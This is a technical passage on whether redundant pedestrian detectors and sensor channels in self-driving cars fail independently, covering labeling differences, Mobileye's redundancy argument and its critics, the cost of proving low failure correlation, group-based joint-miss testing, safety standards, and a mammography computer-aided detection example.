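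The loose criteria produced the most boxes, and many of the extra ones were around small or heavily hidden vehicles, like those affected by the size rule in the example above. Better labels raised average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, by up to 9%, depending on the type of detector. Even under written criteria, about one label in ten was a matter of judgment. Relabeling does not always help. In *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, professional annotators relabeled parts of two large public collections, and Chan, Li and colleagues report that on one of them only some measures improved.

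Average precision does not measure how often two detectors miss the same vehicle. One could measure this with little extra work using the 12 networks. For each type of detector, one could count the vehicles that both networks in a pair miss when their labels differ, and compare that with the count for pairs trained on the same labels from different random starting weights.

Different definitions also create disagreements that don't make the car safer. Suppose A's annotators label cyclists as pedestrians, B's do not, and the car has a separate system for cyclists. If cyclists make up 5% of encounters, and in another 0.4% one detector misses a real pedestrian that the other sees, more than nine in ten disagreements between the detectors come from the difference in definitions. An engineer who measured diversity by counting disagreements would conclude that the pair is very diverse, and anyone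 searching the disagreements for real misses would have to filter out the cyclists first.

The way annotators draw boxes can have the same effect. If only 40% of a man's body is visible above a parked car, A's annotators might box the visible part while B's box his whole body. Both detectors would find him, but A's box would cover only 40% of B's. Scoring programs usually count a detection only when the overlap between two boxes exceeds half of their combined area, so a test using B's labels would record a miss for A. The car maker therefore has to test both channels against one definition, based on what the car must brake for, even if it trains them on different ones.

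### Changing the question

Annotators who search a whole frame for people can overlook someone. They are less likely to do so if the supplier shows them one small region at a time and asks whether it contains a person, but then they can only judge the regions that someone or some program has selected. The supplier could also ask them to mark the road surface where the car could safely drive. An annotator who cannot tell whether a dark shape is a person or a bin would still leave it out of the drivable area. But a detector trained on those labels would brake for bins too, and outlining the road in every frame takes longer than drawing a few boxes.

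There is some evidence that the labeling procedure changes the answers. When Northcutt and colleagues compared online workers with experts on the same flagged images, the workers preferred the model's suggested label for 25% of the images and the experts for 18%. The experts more often decided that neither the original nor the suggested label was right, and Northcutt and colleagues suggest that this was because they knew of a better one. The experts also spent 67 seconds on each image and the workers five, so it is hard to separate the effects of expertise, time and the form of the question.

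Another option is to train channel A on annotators' majority decisions and channel B on the share of annotators who saw a person. If 40% of annotators notice a figure at dusk, A learns "no person", while B learns a probability of 0.4 and can brake if its threshold is below that. Peterson and colleagues found that training on such distributions raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and from 49.4% to 51.4% on photographs least like the training images. They did not pair these networks with conventionally trained ones, so the effect on joint failures is unknown. At the rate they paid, 51 judgments cost about 38 cents per image, and a single judgment less than one cent. Boxes in street scenes would cost far more.

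### Labels from measurements and from hindsight

A laser scanner (lidar) measures the distance to whatever its beam hits and does not depend on daylight. A supplier that collects data with one can label an upright object on the road at dusk even if an annotator would see nothing in the camera image. Customers' cars don't need the scanner. In lidar data, though, a distant person appears as only a few points, and a narrow post can look much like a person standing still.

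Hindsight labeling uses later frames instead of a second sensor. An annotator finds a pedestrian in a frame where she is ten meters away and plainly visible, then follows her back through the recording to the frames where she was a few gray pixels. The car has to decide whether to brake during those early frames. The method doesn't work for people who cross at the edge of the scene or disappear behind a van before the car gets near, because no frame shows them clearly.

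Either method can fix only the part of the difficulty that comes from the labels. A camera may record faint differences in brightness that annotators do not notice on a screen, and correct labels can teach a network to use them. If the camera recorded nothing of a person, a correct label teaches the network to report people where it has no evidence of any. This seems to happen in practice in the footage that Chan, Li and colleagues relabeled. The dataset's original boxes were converted from three-dimensional boxes and linked across frames, and only vehicles that could be identified consistently were kept. The Warwick team judged that 612 boxes (8.2%) were wrong or contained a completely hidden vehicle. Deleting these boxes from the training data improved two of the three types of detector, but not the transformer. Some clearly visible vehicles had no box, plausibly because vehicles that were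 hard to follow from frame to frame had been discarded.

### Splitting or merging the labels

The car maker could give conventional labels to A and hindsight labels to B, or merge the two sets and give the result to both. Suppose people at dusk and people who appear only briefly each account for 2,000 encounters per million. Conventional labels lead to a difficulty of 0.4 at dusk and 0.1 for brief appearances, and hindsight labels lead to the reverse. Two detectors trained on the same kind of label both miss the person in 340 encounters per million. With one detector trained on each kind, the number falls to 160. Merging the labels by keeping every box from either set would reduce it to 40 if both difficulties fell to 0.1.

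As with pooled footage, merging the label sets works better than splitting them as long as the additional labels are correct. Merging costs more because annotators must label all the footage twice. The car maker may prefer to keep the sets apart if false boxes from either method cause needless braking, or if the network learns from the labels to rely on things the camera cannot show. Neither arrangement helps people whom both methods' rules leave out.

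## Independence claims for deployed systems and what testing can show

Some companies already rely on the product rule for cars on the road. The clearest example is Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, which uses cameras for one perception channel and radar and lidar for the other. Because the two channels receive different physical signals, they are more separate than they would be if they differed only in footage or annotators. This design should therefore come as close as any current one to justifying the multiplication of two failure rates.

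### Mobileye's argument

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper by Mobileye researchers, sets a target of one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, which is what 3.3 million cars drive in a year. The paper instead proposes three subsystems that use different technologies and decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. The car then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it.

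The argument does not assume exact independence. It assumes that two subsystems err together at most c times as often as independence predicts:

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs).

If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, the majority misses one with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for false alarms, so the total is at most 6cp². With c = 1, each subsystem can make one mistake of each kind in about 77,000 hours and the system still meets the target. The paper concludes that around 100,000 test examples could replace a billion.

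The required testing grows only with the square root of c, so a moderate c increases it relatively little. The students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together 36 times as often as independence predicts, and a c of 36 would raise the test hours sixfold. But for two channels that each fail with probability p, c equals 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, so it rises as the channels improve unless their failure correlation ρ falls at the same rate. At one mistake in 77,000 hours, a correlation of 0.01 already makes c nearly 800. If the correlation stayed at 0.01, each subsystem would be allowed only one mistake of each kind in 60 million hours.

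The paper assumes that c is small and defends the assumption with examples. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog and heavy rain affect both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar tends to report objects that are not there. These are good reasons to expect less overlap in failures than between two cameras. But they concern the sensors, and the networks that interpret the signals may still have learned from labels that follow the same rule about who counts as a pedestrian.

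Mobileye later reduced the design to two subsystems. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each subsystem builds its own full model of the surroundings, and the production car then combines the two models. Mobileye also varies the algorithms within a subsystem, for example by recognizing vehicles from their appearance in one image and by triangulating them from several cameras. The company describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, without a constant like c.

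Its validation figures fit that rule. Mobileye puts the testing at tens of thousands of hours per subsystem, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors before building a model. (Its earlier article, *AV safety demands true redundancy*, compares tens of thousands with "millions".) If each subsystem fails once in 20,000 hours, multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 400 million hours. With a correlation of 0.01 between the failures, it would be one in about two million hours, or about 200 times as often.

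Mobileye has since widened its safety argument. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, write that a long average time between failures is critical, but that a developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks. In June 2026, CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026) reported that the company planned to deploy about 100 robotaxis in an American city from 2027 and hoped to reach about 17,000 within five years. In late October, Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026) quoted its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, calling driverless performance "a critical milestone" still to come. The product rule therefore remains a design argument that Mobileye has yet to support with large-scale driverless operation.

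### Objections and a rival design

An article relayed by MacSurfer accepts that different sensors have different strengths, but says that treating their failures as uncorrelated is a much bigger leap and that Mobileye's calculation is wrong if the failures are correlated. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the company for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that the failures are uncorrelated. The article slightly overstates the 2017 claim, which allowed for some dependence. The criticism applies fully to the later claim that the two miss probabilities can simply be multiplied.

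*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that different sensors can share. It treats independence as a reasonable assumption for isolated environmental problems, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while radar keeps measuring distance. The assumption is less reasonable for software faults that freeze or delay data, and for calibration faults that shift where objects appear to be while every sensor looks healthy. Separate world models would help against a calibration error in one subsystem, but not against a faulty clock that both subsystems use for timing.

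Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, instead combines different types of sensor because together they give a far better view than any one alone. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says they are "not backups to each other", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He also argues that weak sensing reaches a safety ceiling too early, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). Mobileye criticizes combining sensors this way as complementary sensing rather than redundancy.

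Combining the sensors' raw signals can help detect a pedestrian whom two separate channels could both miss, since two faint signals may be enough evidence together. But a system that combines signals early has no separate channels whose failure rates could be multiplied, and Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that such a system can only be tested directly.

Direct evidence accumulates slowly. Electrek reports that Waymo has driven 220 million driverless miles, or about 354 million kilometers. If Waymo had covered that distance without a fatal accident, it could claim with about 76% confidence to match human drivers, based on the German benchmark of 250 million kilometers per fatal accident. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 750 million kilometers without one. The calculation treats every software release over that distance as one system.

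*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses redundancy to avoid a scenario test that engineers would have to repeat two million times on a track. Its example relies on two-out-of-three voting between radar, camera and lidar channels described as "(mostly) independent". How much testing this saves depends on how far the channels are from full independence.

### What a small correlation costs

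When p is small, the joint failure probability is about ρp + p² by the earlier formula. If ρ is much larger than p, the first term dominates, so each channel's failure rate can be at most 1/ρ times the pair's. With a correlation of 0.01, testing the channels separately instead of as a pair therefore reduces the required test data by a factor of at most 100, however reliable the channels are.

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated how many labeled frames a car maker would need with three channels and with correlated channels. The table compares these estimates with those for the direct test and the two independent channels described earlier, using the same lenient assumptions and labeling cost per frame.

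| System | Labeled frames | Labeling cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion | 1.16 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | 40 million |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion | 29 billion |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Three channels, correlations of 0.01 | 5 billion | 3.9 billion |

Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 need 37 billion frames rather than 15 billion because each channel has its own test set and each test must meet a stricter standard to keep the overall confidence at 95%. The figure of five billion frames for three channels assumes that the third channel's failures also have a correlation of 0.01 with the joint failures of the first two. At the correlation of 0.58 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for networks trained on separate halves of the letters, testing two channels separately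 would take about 2.1 trillion frames, more than testing the pair directly would take.

The 52 million figure also depends on the choice of demand. It comes from multiplying failure probabilities per kilometer, although the test set contains one frame for every ten meters. Treating each frame as a separate demand and assuming independence per frame would cut the number to about 5 million. The estimates with correlated failures would barely change, because ρp is proportional to p. An assessor who accepts the product rule therefore needs to know which unit the two probabilities refer to, since a smaller unit makes the same detectors look safer.

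*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) applies the same condition to validation targets, which are the amounts of driving a developer must complete without unacceptable failures. Redundancy can reduce these targets only after the developer has shown that the channels are independent or has included their dependence in the statistical model. The paper describes two statistical models from earlier work by Berk and colleagues, a binomial model that assumes independent sensor errors and a beta-binomial model that does not.

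The beta-binomial model is the Eckhardt–Lee model with the added assumption that difficulty, θ(x), varies across demands according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, two given channels fail together 11 times per million demands, as in the general formula. Three channels fail together 0.23 times per million, compared with 0.001 under independence. A two-out-of-three system fails about 33 times per million, compared with three under independence.

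The predicted number of triple failures depends partly on the chosen curve. If 9% of demands had a difficulty of 0.011 and the rest never caused a failure, p and ρ would be the same, but three channels would fail together only about half as often as under the beta-binomial model. Data on pairs of channels cannot show which curve is right.

### Why a low correlation is so hard to prove

Gottschalk and colleagues show that measuring ρ once and then testing the channels separately saves almost no testing compared with testing the whole system directly. For the product rule to be useful, ρ must be about as small as p, which is the square root of the target t for the pair. Even if the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured on N demands scatters around zero by roughly 1/√N. Showing that ρ is below √t therefore takes several times 1/t demands, about the same number as a direct test of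 the whole system.

The car maker would get the same result by collecting pedestrians that A missed and counting how many B also missed. Suppose A misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and B catches all of A's misses in the sample. The table gives the sample size needed to support each claim about B with 95% confidence, treating A's miss rate as known.

| Claimed chance that B misses a pedestrian A missed | A's misses needed | Encounters to collect | Joint miss rate supported |
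|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 29,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 59,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 299,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (independence) | 2,995 | 3 million | 1 in a million |

The number of encounters needed is always about three divided by the joint miss rate, just as in a direct test. But a smaller claimed benefit from the second detector takes fewer encounters to support. With 59,000 labeled encounters, the car maker could defend a twentyfold reduction in misses without assuming anything about independence. This may be worth far more to a safety argument than an unproven thousandfold reduction.

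### Counting joint failures by group

An assessor can learn more from the same number of labels by testing difficult encounters more often than they occur on the road. The assessor first groups encounters by conditions such as lighting, distance and how much of the person is visible. The groups must not be based on either detector's output, since two confident detectors can make the same mistake. The assessor then runs both detectors on the same encounters, counts the joint misses in each group, and averages the groups' joint miss rates, weighting each by the group's share of the demand profile.

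In this invented example, the car maker tests 37,000 encounters. Each of the four upper bounds holds with 98.75% confidence, so all four hold together with 95% confidence.

| Group | Share of encounters | Tested | A missed | B missed | Both missed | Joint misses per million, all encounters | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, in clear view | 90% | 20,000 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
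| Lit street at night | 9% | 10,000 | 20 | 15 | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| Dark clothes, unlit road | 0.9% | 5,000 | 400 | 300 | 60 | 108 | 144 |
| Mostly hidden | 0.1% | 2,000 | 900 | 800 | 500 | 250 | 272 |
| Total | 100% | 37,000 | | | | 367 | 670 |

For people in dark clothes, both detectors missed the same 60 of 5,000, or 1.2%. Such encounters make up 0.9% of the profile, so they contribute 0.012 × 0.009, or 108 joint misses per million encounters. Dividing all 561 joint misses by the 37,000 tests gives a rate of 1.5%, which is forty times too high because the test deliberately contains many difficult encounters.

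Weighted in the same way, A misses about 1,620 pedestrians per million and B about 1,120. The product rule therefore gives fewer than two joint misses per million, while the count gives 367. Multiplying the two rates within each group and then adding up the groups gives 224, which is still too low. The groups still mix encounters of different difficulty, so an assessor should count joint failures within them rather than assume independence.

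Most of the estimated joint misses involve hidden people, who make up only one encounter in 1,000. A third dataset might do little for them, but slowing down beside parked vans would give either detector more time. The upper bound comes mainly from daylight, which accounts for nine encounters in ten. No joint miss occurred in 20,000 daylight encounters, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of 4.4 in 20,000. Reducing daylight's contribution to the bound to one per million by testing alone would take nearly four million encounters.

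When a group has too few joint tests, the assessor can use cautious bounds. The two detectors cannot both miss someone more often than the better one does alone. Suppose supplier B has separately tested its detector on 500,000 daylight encounters that represent the same conditions and found ten misses. The upper bound on B's own miss rate is then about four in 100,000, which lowers the daylight contribution from 197 to 36 and the total from 670 to 509. The assessor can also train several detectors by each recipe, measure how often two detectors from the same recipe fail together, and use the average of the two recipes' rates as a bound, following the inequality derived earlier. That bound applies to the average pair the recipes produce and may not hold for the particular pair in the car.

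The car maker can also use the groups to recalculate the result for another city without new tests, as long as the encounters within each group remain similar. If people in dark clothes on unlit roads make up 4.5% of encounters instead of 0.9%, and daylight encounters fall by the same amount, the estimate rises from 367 to about 800 joint misses per million and the upper bound rises to about 1,240. The car maker can't use the old tests to estimate joint misses in conditions that no group covers, such as snow.

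The procedure still depends on the test labels. The 561 apparent joint misses are few enough to check by hand for wrong labels, but this check cannot find pedestrians that nobody labeled. The groups must also be fixed before the test, because an assessor who draws the boundaries after seeing the failures can make the result look better than it is.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a dependent failure analysis when a safety argument relies on independent elements. Developers look for single causes that could disable both elements and for failures that could spread from one to the other. The 2018 edition deals mainly with hardware and conventional software. By the same reasoning, a labeling guideline, annotation contractor or pretrained network shared by the two detectors would be a possible common cause.

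ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles published in late 2024, covers data in more detail, including how developers specify, collect and check their datasets. Checking each dataset for quality does not reveal whether two good datasets share the same omission. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, which should justify any reliance on independence between redundant parts. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024 and began work on a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440.

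All of these leave the developer to justify how much protection separate data provides. A list of shared influences is a useful start, but it cannot show how often the detectors fail together, so the safety case should include both the analysis and the joint counts.

### Radiologists and computer-aided detection

Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues applied the idea of difficulty to breast cancer screening, where a person and a machine form the redundant pair. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram to help catch cancers that a radiologist or other trained reader might overlook. The reader then decides whether to recall the patient.

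Povyakalo, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed a study in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the software. The original study found no significant effect on average. The team estimated each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and ranked the readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases.

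For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software raised the chance of detecting the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered the chance of detecting the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points. The second estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7 points), and the team chose the groups after seeing the data. Still, the average combined two opposite effects, and the harm was in detecting difficult cancers, where a second opinion matters most.

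One plausible explanation is that readers are reassured when the software marks nothing. Suppose the software misses 60% of difficult cancers, and a reader working alone misses 30% of them. With the software, the reader misses 20% of the cancers it marks and 45% of those it does not. The reader now misses 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 35% of difficult cancers, more than when working alone. If the software misses only 5% of easy cancers, the same habit does little harm there, and the marks can still improve detection.

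The two models assume that each channel works without knowing the other's answer, and that assumption fails here. Testing the software and the unaided reader separately would not have revealed the problem, even if the tester had grouped the cancers by difficulty and counted the joint failures. The test has to include the reader using the software. Similarly, when a human driver supervises a car's detectors, the car maker has to test the driver and detectors together, because the driver may watch the road less closely after the car has braked correctly for months.
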